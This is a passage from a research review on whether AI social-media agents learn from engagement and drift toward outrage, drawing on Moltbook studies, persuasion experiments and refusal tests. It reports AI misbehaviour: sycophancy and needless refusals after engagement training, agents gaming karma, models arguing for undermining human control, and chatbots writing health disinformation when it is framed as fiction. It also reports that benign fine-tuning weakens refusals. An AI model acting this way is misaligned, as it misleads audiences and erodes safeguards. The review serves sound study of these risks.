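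| Meta's heart-trained assistant | Hearts | Trained on past chats | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Lower helpfulness and safety scores, needless goodbyes |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Annotators' rankings, thumbs-up, continued chats | A new version about every month | Safety filters, limit on reward scores | Broken instructions, needless refusals |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs up and down, among other rewards | Periodic update | Standard tests, live tests, expert testers | Sycophancy, noticed after release |
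| Persuasion models | Change in opinion | One round on past conversations | None specific to accuracy | Inaccurate claims |

None of these models received the reactions to one post before writing the next, and none of the studies measured moral outrage. *LOLA* comes closer to live adaptation. It combines a trained model's predictions with an algorithm that shifts traffic between headlines as clicks arrive, but it only chooses among existing headlines.

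Slow training gives people time to inspect a model before it reaches an audience, although OpenAI's testers had that time and the company still released the update. Slow training also lets a company pool a huge number of reactions. A reliable test of a gain like AdLlama's, from 3.1 to 3.3 percent, takes about 120,000 impressions of each version, by the sample-size formula used earlier. An agent whose posts get 3,000 views each, like most of Mara's videos, would need 40 posts in each style, and more if some topics are more popular than others. An operator with a hundred such accounts could collect enough views in a day.

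## AI agents already posting on live platforms

The models in the previous section learned from batches of old reactions, but an agent on a live platform can see how one post did before it writes the next. Much of the research on such agents concerns Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, while people watch. More than 2.8 million agents registered within three weeks, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Meta later acquired the site (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*).

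Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes their routine. A timer starts the agent, every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from February 5. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Other agents can vote a post up or down, and these votes count toward its author's running score, called karma.

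### Two tests of whether upvotes change what agents write

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested whether Moltbook agents write more of what scored well. The researchers converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0 for texts with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. They split each agent's history into windows of ten posts. In each window, they averaged the embeddings of the three posts with the best scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and of the three with the worst, and then checked where the next ten posts went:

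Δtop = distance(next window, top posts) − distance(current window, top posts)

Δbottom = distance(next window, bottom posts) − distance(current window, bottom posts)

net progress = Δbottom − Δtop

Net progress is positive if the agent moves toward its successes, away from its failures, or both.

Suppose an agent writes five posts about consciousness and five about spreadsheets, which we treat as completely unrelated subjects. The three best posts are all about consciousness and the three worst are all about spreadsheets. The average of the ten posts is 0.293 from both the top three and the bottom three. If eight of the next ten posts are about consciousness and two are about spreadsheets, the distance to the top posts falls to 0.030 and the distance to the bottom posts rises to 0.757, for net progress of about 0.73. An agent that repeats its five-and-five mix scores zero. An agent that drops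 both subjects for an unrelated third also scores zero, because it moves equally far from the top and bottom posts.

The researchers then shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation, to see what net progress would be if votes were unrelated to content. The real results centered on zero and almost exactly overlapped the shuffled ones. A version that compared short sequences of words instead of meanings produced the same result. The researchers concluded that agents ignore the community's feedback.

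In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They studied 9,214 agents that had at least three posts and a persona, meaning a profile description of at least 50 characters. They split each agent's history at its most upvoted post and measured how similar the posts on either side were to the persona. Similarity fell for 71 percent of the agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it.

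### Why the two studies disagree

Both measurements could be correct. An agent that switches from posting about consciousness and spreadsheets to posting about cryptocurrency moves away from its persona without moving toward anything that earned it upvotes. To show that the upvotes caused the move, Feng and colleagues would have needed a comparison like the shuffled scores, such as splitting each history at a randomly chosen post, but they report none for this test.

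Another of their results suggests that similarity would have fallen anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, which were not selected for having had a hit, the average similarity between an agent's persona and everything it had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. This decline is smaller than the one around the most upvoted post, but it understates how much the later posts changed because the measure also includes the early ones.

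Spam may explain much of the rest. Posts that "minted" a Moltbook token, which consist of a line of code, made up 57.2 percent of all posts in the data. Agents published 356,389 of them on February 9 alone. The selection rule for the persona test did not exclude these posts. If an ordinary post had a similarity of 0.35 to its author's persona and a minting post had a similarity of 0.05, an agent that used 30 percent of its later posts for minting would see its average fall from 0.35 to 0.26, about the drop that Feng and colleagues found. Many agents probably had their biggest hit before this surge, since attention was highest at the start. Chen and colleagues found that the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 by mid-February.

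Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after a hit, but they measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. If the hit falls at a random point among *n* posts, that share averages

(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*

or 33 percent for an agent with three posts and nearly 50 percent for one with hundreds. The observed share ran from about 60 percent for agents with the highest karma down to about 35 percent for those in the middle. Most of this range could arise by chance, given that agents averaged seven posts each. An early hit would push the share above 50 percent even if the agent kept posting at the same rate.

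*The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists a shift toward upvoted patterns among the safety threats from agents. The persona test does not show such a shift, because it never compares later posts with the upvoted one.

### Did the feedback reach the agents?

Finding no adaptation does not prove that agents can't adapt, because many of them may never have read their own scores. Until about March 1, Moltbook's checklist for agents did not include looking for replies to their own posts, and both studies used data from before then. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no persistent memory across sessions, while Chen and colleagues say OpenClaw agents do have persistent memory. Whether an agent has it probably depends on how its owner set it up.

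The agents also received little feedback. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9 percent of posts and 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes, and the median agent had a karma of 1. If only one post in a window of ten has an upvote, the other nine are tied, and the "top three" includes two posts that nobody upvoted. This would pull net progress toward zero even for an agent that was trying to learn.

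The votes that posts did receive carried little information about the writing. A post's length had a correlation of only 0.063 with its upvotes, so it explained about 0.4 percent of the variation. Having an established author with high karma was a better predictor of whether a post got any response than anything in its text.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel et al., 2026), a longer study that followed Moltbook until mid-June, gives further evidence against adaptation. Agents whose posts were more varied, or differed more from other agents' posts, tended to get more replies than was usual for their community and week (rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.33). If agents were learning from replies, their posts should have become more varied and more distinctive, but 65 percent of the 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks became less varied. These correlations compare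 different agents, however, so an agent that changed its own style might not have received more replies.

In a survey by Lai and colleagues, however, 34 of 50 owners said other agents' reactions influenced their agent quite a bit or a great deal. All of them owned agents that were more distinctive than average. People who watch an agent closely may notice responses that a measure of average meaning misses, but they may also see patterns that aren't there.

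The agents responded to Moltbook's instructions. In its checklist of about March 1, Moltbook told them not to post just because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. It also told them to upvote everything they enjoyed, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, but the fall in posting was far larger than any change researchers have traced to votes.

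### Conflict on a network of agents

Neither test measures whether agents write more angrily after anger has earned them upvotes, and existing studies report only how much hostility there is. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label posts and comments from Moltbook and Reddit. The share of hostile posts was similar on both sites, but agents' comments were hostile much less often than people's. Ting and colleagues classified 248 of 3,050 posts and 318 of 5,839 comments as negative.

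Of the comments under hostile posts, 13.7 percent were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent under other posts. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a thread's subject could also make both the post and its comments hostile. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 36 percent of political content on Moltbook as insulting or harassing, compared with 3 percent of all content. Only 0.3 percent of all content was political.

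The low rate of insults does not mean that the site was harmless. The same classification labeled 17 percent of the content manipulative and 7 percent malicious, mostly because of scams and similar material. The ten authors with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, which Zerhoudi and colleagues take as a sign that voting fails to penalize harm. However, those authors wrote roughly 276,000 posts and comments, so they earned about 0.3 upvotes per item, compared with about 0.9 for authors in general. Their totals were high because they wrote so much. (They may also have written mostly comments, which earn fewer votes than posts.)

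Optimizing for comments may encourage provocation more than optimizing for votes does. On Moltbook, posts by agents with negative karma averaged 63 comments, well above the site's norm. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to provocative accounts triggering waves of automated replies. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and comments shared almost no vocabulary with the posts they appeared under. An agent that maximized comments on Moltbook would therefore learn what triggers automated replies from other people's agents.

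The main reason not to generalize from Moltbook to human audiences is that its voters are language models following a checklist, and most of them have had training that favors politeness. In Brady and colleagues' study, Twitter users who expressed outrage got likes from people who were also outraged. Agents may not get that reward on a network whose audience rarely expresses anger.

### How much was the owners' doing?

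*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of the posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents founded a religion, claimed to be conscious and declared humanity obsolete. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a flaw in the site let anyone post as any agent. The posts would be the best evidence of a drift toward sensationalism if agents had written them because such posts drew attention.

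Li's method assumes that an agent waking on a timer should post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post will interrupt the rhythm. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18. Three posts within half an hour followed by a long gap would give well over 1. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced.

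Irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, with typical gaps of less than four minutes, which suggests scripts that run in bursts. Li's main check also has problems, because Li gives contradictory explanations for its results. After a 44-hour shutdown, every agent had to log in again, and 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li attributes this to attentive people reconnecting their agents first. But the share of agents with regular timing was unusually high over the first few days after the restart, which Li attributes to agents that needed no manual reconnection.

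Li also reports that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify the originators of only four from timing data. Since 15.3 percent of agents counted as autonomous, four agents chosen at random would include no autonomous ones 51 percent of the time (0.847⁴). Stronger evidence of human involvement is that anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of posts after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. At least some of the sensational material seems to have depended on people who followed the site for a few days and then lost interest.

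Owners also steer their agents in less dramatic ways. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 50 of 53 owners had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds did so at least once a week. One interviewee's agent wrote about food affordability, and when its responses became repetitive, he broadened its subject to finance. Someone who saw only the posts could easily mistake that change for the agent's own response to a shrinking audience.

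### Agents that seek karma

Agents have little reason to seek approval unless they are told to, so the most informative ones are those whose owners want a high score. Lai and colleagues interviewed one such owner, who used his agent for promotion and reach. He cared little what it wrote as long as its karma grew and nobody flagged it as spam. When asked about its work, the agent wrote, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." Its posts were less varied than those of about three quarters of the agents on the site.

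The agent may have found a formula and stuck to it, but a narrow promotional task would produce the same repetition without any feedback. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists another case, an agent central to the network whose profile read "speedrunning Moltbook karma." Such profiles are a poor guide to behavior, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile.

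Li found 118 identical posts offering to trade "Karma for Karma," all from accounts with very irregular timing. An agent with no reputation to protect could find it easier to collect votes this way than to learn what its audience enjoys.

### When people are the audience

On *AI-Gram*, the image network described earlier, people can like what agents post, and the agents see the counts. When the researchers wrote their paper, the network's 1,007 agents had published 6,255 posts, or about six each, which is too few to compare an agent's successive windows of ten posts. The site also avoids ranking posts by engagement, so popular posts don't gain extra exposure as they would on most human networks.

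Much larger datasets cover people who post with AI's help. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, written between June 2025 and February 2026. A detector scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. Compared with the same author's other posts, a post that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5 percent more engagement. At that rate, a post that scored 1 would get about 16 percent more engagement than one that scored 0.

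Differences in length accounted for 60 percent of the extra engagement and the absence of links for 34 percent, so emotion had little to do with it. Explicit requests for engagement, such as "comment below," contributed much less because few posts contained them, although posts that asked for comments got about 60 percent more comments. Posts with a more positive tone got more engagement. Politics was the subject of 1.6 percent of posts by the people who used AI most, compared with 5.9 percent by those who used it least. An agent that learned from LinkedIn's engagement counts might therefore write longer posts and ask for comments more often without writing angrier posts. The study did not measure outrage, which probably does worse on a professional network than on X.

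Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of authors' posting histories. Authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6 percent more engagement per post in the second half, while those whose scores fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4 percent less. This may not show that adopting AI increases engagement. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and their average scores nearly swapped, going from 0.412 to 0.579 in the first group and from 0.580 to 0.414 in the second. The typical author in this comparison had only seven posts, and we would see the same pattern if most of these authors had a stable habit and their scores varied by chance from post to post.

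Publishing music costs almost nothing, which lets AI-generated tracks reach streaming services in large numbers. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used programs to play the tracks and collect royalties. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

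Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so low demand is only part of the explanation. Still, the figures suggest that many uploaders are not trying to please listeners. An uploader who also controls the fake listeners has no need to adapt to anyone's taste. An agent trained on that uploader's stream counts would mostly learn what the uploader's own bots had played.

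### An agent that adapts and an owner who discards

The public can see what AI-run video channels, artificial influencers and content farms (which publish huge amounts of cheaply made material for income) post, but not the prompts, the rejected drafts or the accounts that the owner abandoned. A channel may become more sensational because its agent learned from engagement counts, because its owner rewrote the prompt, or because a best-of-*n* script picked the draft with the highest score. A group of channels can also become more sensational through selection, as with the cooking channels earlier, and this happens much faster if the owner copies the surviving channels.

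Suppose someone opens 40 AI-run channels, ten with angry titles and 30 with calm ones, and the angry ones always get more views. At the end of each month, the owner replaces the 20 channels with the fewest views with copies of the other 20. All ten angry channels and ten calm ones survive the first month, so after copying, half of the channels are angry. After the second month, all of them are, even though no agent has changed its tone. Human creators can't duplicate a successful rival overnight, although they can imitate one.

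Turnover on Moltbook was high, but nobody has shown that poor scores caused it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent before a 40-day period ended. Chen and colleagues found that comments became more positive as activity declined, and they suggest that casual participants left first while committed ones stayed. If they are right, selection made the site's comments more positive, the opposite of what happened to the 40 channels.

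Owners could separate these explanations with records they already have or could easily keep. They would need to log every prompt change, save rejected drafts, and keep running unsuccessful agents. They could then show half the agents their real view counts and the other half their counts in shuffled order. If only the agents with real counts moved toward their most popular posts, the feedback would be changing what the agents wrote. If neither group moved, but the posts and channels the owner would normally have kept were angrier than the rest, the owner's choices would be producing the drift.

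## Which features of human adaptation carry over to AI agents

A more alarming prediction than simple adaptation is that, given the same feedback, agents would shift further toward outrage and exaggeration than human creators do. This prediction follows from five premises.

1. Audiences reward some harmful content.
2. The reward reaches agents or their owners.
3. Agents or their owners change what they publish in response.
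4. They respond faster than people do, or search through more alternatives.
5. Nothing else holds them back.

The last premise is false as written, since most models refuse some requests. But the argument only requires agents to be less restrained than people.

### The reward and the response

*Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) reports that Weibo influencers' posts flagged for rhetorical distortion got about 20 percent more reposts and 22 percent more likes than the same account's other posts, after adjusting for length. Comparing posts within an account removes differences in audience size. But the analysis was exploratory, and human annotators almost never agreed with the labels for one type of distortion, so the size of the engagement reward for distortion is uncertain.

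The main objection is that audiences reward different things on different platforms. Positive posts did better on LinkedIn, and angry words had no clear effect on clicks at Upworthy. An agent that followed its audience perfectly would become calmer on some platforms. This narrows the prediction but doesn't refute it, because amplification could still happen on Weibo or X.

Operators can easily give agents their engagement counts, but there is little evidence that agents act on them. Moltbook's agents did not make their posts more like the ones that got upvotes, and the models in *Moloch's Bargain* changed because researchers trained them. LinkedIn data from Wu and colleagues also suggest that ordinary AI writing does not follow engagement closely. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, both of which went with more engagement. But they also had more emoji and bulleted lines, which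 were not associated with more engagement, and a slightly less positive tone, which went with less.

When agents don't learn, their owners can make up for it by choosing among drafts and closing unpopular channels. The third premise is therefore much safer to assume about owners than about the agents themselves.

### Faster learning and wider search

People adapt only slightly to engagement feedback, and an AI agent could easily adapt more. Twitter's boost experiment hardly changed how much people posted. At the upper end of Brady and colleagues' estimates, doubling the feedback for outrage would raise the share of outraged tweets from, say, 5 percent to only about 5.15 percent. If outrage is normally distributed across tweets, that is a shift in the mean of about 0.015 standard deviations. A script that publishes the highest-scoring of ten drafts would produce the same shift if the correlation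 between outrage and the score were only 0.01.

This comparison probably overstates the script's effect, because ten drafts about one lentil soup vary less in anger than a person's tweets on all subjects. If the drafts vary a tenth as much, the correlation has to be 0.1 for the script to match the human change. The human change may also build up over months. Even so, modest selection could plausibly have a larger effect than likes have on a typical Twitter user.

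Agents can also gather evidence faster. Suppose that distorted posts get 20 percent more likes, and that one standard deviation in an account's likes is a factor of four. The sample-size formula used earlier, applied to the logarithm of likes, gives about 925 posts in each style for a reliable test. Mara, who posts one video a week, would need 35 years to run that test, while an operator with a hundred accounts that each post daily would need 19 days.

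People also copy rivals, of course, but so can an operator, and a rival's failures are harder to notice than one's own.

A wide search is more useful if the drafts are good, and AI is now very good at writing persuasive text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI and human persuaders hold text conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

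In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers' in the current version of the study and nearly three times in the June 2026 version. The ratio of total donations would be smaller because the control group could donate too. If that group gave an average of 30 pence, for example, the average donations in the other two groups would be about 51 and 37 pence.

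Much of AI's advantage in changing opinions came from writing more. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of false claims.

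AI has much less room to use this advantage in a short post. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by language models scored only 0.2 standard deviations higher on engagement than appeals written by people. If scores are normally distributed, a random AI appeal would outscore a random human one about 56 percent of the time. An operator would gain more from publishing many posts than from the quality of any single one.

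In the debate study, 43 expert debaters received eight hours of coaching in which they could see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 2.5. In the 2025 experiments on training models to persuade, choosing replies with a reward model added 2.3 points. These results don't establish that models gain more from feedback than people do, because 2.3 lies within the debaters' range and the two studies used different tasks.

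### What models refuse to write

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which one model is asked to persuade another, which plays a skeptical user. A third model judges whether each message attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for things such as terrorism or abuse, but refused to argue for conspiracy theories and undermining human control only 15 to 20 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly everything, although a higher reasoning setting cut its rate of persuasion attempts on the most extreme topics from about 90 to 25 percent.

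*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026) reports a test of six chatbots with 90 requests each for false health claims. Claude and ChatGPT produced none. Gemini refused all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 that used a character or a fictional story. Copilot, Grok and Meta AI each complied with 54 to 66 of the 90. Copilot ran GPT-5 and ChatGPT ran GPT-5.1, so the difference between those two may come partly from the filters around the models. An agent that uses a model directly may lack those filters.

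The ranking nearly reversed when the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked for fake news graphics. ChatGPT made almost all of them, and its graphics were the most convincing, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 three times, and the other eight models never. Models seem to have learned to avoid recognizable kinds of harm much more than falsehood in general.

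Requests about elections are one recognizable kind. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 test prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and in 94 percent of simulated conversations about influence operations. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, so the refusals were not due to a lack of ability.

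These results contradict the claim that nothing holds agents back. But an owner can pick the most compliant model available, so the lowest refusal rate matters more than the average. Much of what draws engagement also breaks no rule. A line like "You are ruining your lentils" isn't medical disinformation or terrorist propaganda, and a good writing tool wouldn't refuse to produce it. Refusals can block an agent's most extreme drafts while leaving it free to become harsher within what the model allows.

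### Refusals after tuning

Training an agent on its successes can weaken its refusals even if every example is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes how models tuned on ordinary tasks typically comply with many more harmful requests, sometimes reaching the maximum after as few as 100 examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Where refusals had weakened, a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. An operator could therefore use such a classifier as a monitor, but an operator who wants the engagement may choose not to.

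Fine-tuning a model for an audience does not always make harmful output common. In *Moloch's Bargain*, unsafe encouragement in social media posts rose by less than half a percentage point, but nobody had asked those models for harmful posts. Fine-tuning teaches an agent most directly what its audience likes, but it is also the method most likely to damage the agent's safety training, because it changes the model's parameters, while feedback in a prompt and best-of-*n* selection do not change them.

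### When readers know that AI wrote it

Readers could limit the engagement agents get by ignoring posts they know are AI-made. Carney, Riveros and Tully studied TikTok after it introduced a disclosure policy, ran eight experiments, and found that disclosure lowers engagement. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports that the TikTok data covered 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts, and Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports a 7 to 8 percent drop in likes. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker emotional bond with the creator, partly because viewers think the creator made less effort. Concerns about quality did not explain it.

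Other studies find that labeling content as AI-generated has little or no effect. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content on TikTok. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which labels hardly changed whether people said they would engage. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with British adults, found that labels made texts about policies seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policies, but did not change support for them.

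These findings may be compatible, since a 7 percent drop is hard to detect. With likes as variable as in the Weibo example, a reliable test would need about 5,800 labeled posts and as many unlabeled ones. The penalty is probably real but small. A distorted Weibo post with 22 percent more likes would still get about 13 percent more than a plain, unlabeled one if the penalty applied to it.

Labels would favor calm posts over angry ones only if they reduced engagement with emotional posts more. A study from Copenhagen Business School suggests that they do. Sørensen, describing it for the school, writes that engagement dropped most for content that appeals to people's emotions. That might push a labeled agent slightly toward drier material, although the study concerned connection and identification more than anger.

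Creators can also avoid the penalty by not labeling their AI content. In two rounds of data collection for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 58 and 41 percent of the AI content on TikTok had no label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that lower engagement for labeled content gives creators a reason not to disclose. Wu and colleagues studied undisclosed AI use on LinkedIn and found no sign that readers penalized AI text. After adjustments for features such as length and links, a fully AI-written post got about 1 percent more engagement than an unassisted one, with a margin of error of 2.5 percent.

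Readers may still tire of AI writing because so much of it sounds alike. The nearest evidence comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment in a simulated discussion forum. The AI tools generally made people more willing to take part, but with two of them, participants found the comments less informative and lower in quality. A proper test of whether readers tire of AI writing would follow the same people for months.

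If readers do get bored, their boredom may not restrain agents the way it restrains people. Suppose readers lose interest in AI posts generally, and views of everything an agent writes fall by a third. The ranking among its drafts stays the same, so a best-of-*n* script keeps choosing the same style. The owner sees the lost income but may respond by publishing more.

### What a human creator stands to lose

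Mara publishes videos under her own name, so if she insults her viewers and they leave, she can't start over under a new identity the way an owner of anonymous AI channels can. This difference shrinks as an account becomes valuable, because an owner with a million followers also has a reputation to protect. Reputation may also help human creators compete with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom an audience already knows and trusts.

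Fatigue seems to limit the quantity of people's work more than its quality. In the persuasion experiments, human persuaders often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective. But they were well paid and their sessions were limited in length, and an agent does not need either of these conditions.

Models' refusals resemble acts of conscience, and models often explain them in moral terms. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70 percent of the reasons models gave for not complying with harmful requests were ethical, as were 92 percent of those given by Claude Opus 4.6. Older models such as GPT-4o mostly refused without giving a reason. A refusal keeps a post out of the feed whether or not the model explains it.

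Human conscience can work after the fact. Someone who rereads a month of her own posts may dislike what she has become and stop. A model that judges each request separately could refuse an extreme post and still approve a hundred small steps toward it, unless someone designs the agent to review its own history. But conscience clearly fails to restrain many people online, so an agent could match them even if its own restraint were imperfect.

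The law restrains owners, since an agent can't pay a fine. Few laws concern ordinary outrage. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US bill that OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* endorses, would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates for election purposes. The word "knowingly" could exempt an owner who lets an agent post unattended, because the owner may never have read the offending post.

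### People who post with AI's help

Many accounts fall between Mara and an autonomous agent. Their owners write with AI but approve and sign each post, so they still have reputations to protect, but drafting takes less effort. Among LinkedIn authors with at least two posts, the top fifth by AI use asked readers to comment in 3.4 percent of their posts, compared with 1.0 percent for the bottom fifth.

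The increase in posting looks modest. Authors whose AI scores rose posted 10.7 percent more often in the second half of their histories, but those whose scores fell also posted 4.5 percent more often. Across all authors, a rise of 0.1 in the AI score was associated with 1.7 percent more posts. Wu and colleagues note that people may use AI more for posts they especially want to succeed, so AI may not be the cause of the extra engagement or the extra posting.

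AI editing can also change what people appear to believe, even without engagement feedback. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) tested nine models by asking them to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example toward gun control and against atheism. A person who clicks "improve" because the result sounds livelier may therefore publish a stronger or different view.

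The researchers model what happens when everyone's posts pass through such an editor. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the editor changes an opinion *x* to

*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

where ν is the opinion the editor pulls toward and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull. People then update by averaging their original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited posts they read. If everyone starts at the same opinion *x*₀, the group settles at

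[λ*x*₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)ν] ÷ [1 − (1 − λ)*m*]

Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5, the editor moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.8, and people give that starting opinion a weight of 0.2. A single edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53, but the group settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. If the editor also favored exaggeration, and tone spread in the same way, a platform could become more sensational even though its human authors approved every word.

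The table rates how strongly each human mechanism is likely to operate in agents.

| Human mechanism | Likely strength in agents | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from likes on one's own posts | Weak when counts arrive in a prompt, stronger after training on them | Moltbook records, tests on coding tasks, training experiments |
| Copying what others post | Moderate, since models readily imitate text in their prompts | Laboratory tests and simulations, but no drift toward popular posts on Moltbook |
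| Choosing the most promising draft | Strong | Calculation, tests of ads and persuasive replies |
| Quitting after failure | Strong if owners close and copy channels | Reasoning from examples, no records of owners' decisions |
| Wanting income or influence | As strong as in the owner | Pay experiment and interviews with people |
| Enjoying or dreading hostile replies | None, unless the operator's score includes replies | Formal models |
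| Protecting a reputation | Weak for anonymous accounts, moderate for established ones | Mostly reasoning, some support from disclosure studies |
| Fatigue and lack of time | Very weak | Measured writing speeds, large differences in volume |
| Conscience | Strong against extreme requests, weak against ordinary provocation, weaker after tuning | Refusal tests, tuning experiments |
| Fear of legal trouble | Depends on the owner | Reasoning from a proposed law, no measurements |

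## Changing what platforms rank and show

A platform can change what it rewards without knowing whether a person, an agent or a best-of-*n* script wrote a post. If angry posts no longer reach more people than other posts do, all three lose the extra views.

Most experiments with new rankings, however, change the feeds of only a small share of viewers, which hardly affects any creator. Suppose a platform runs an experiment on 1 percent of Mara's viewers and hides nine tenths of her angry videos from them. An angry video that would have had 3,000 views would lose about 27, too few for Mara or an agent to notice. To learn how creators respond, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone, or for all posts by a random group of creators.

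### Ranking by what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a list of the newest tweets. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then rated the tweets from both sets in random order. The newest tweets already reflect each user's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison isolates what the ranking adds.

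The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. If anger is normally distributed, a random political tweet from the ranked set would be angrier than one from the chronological set about 70 percent of the time. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward users' political opponents or their own side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets.

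The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they wanted to see less, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. An agent that writes for one party could therefore keep insulting the other.

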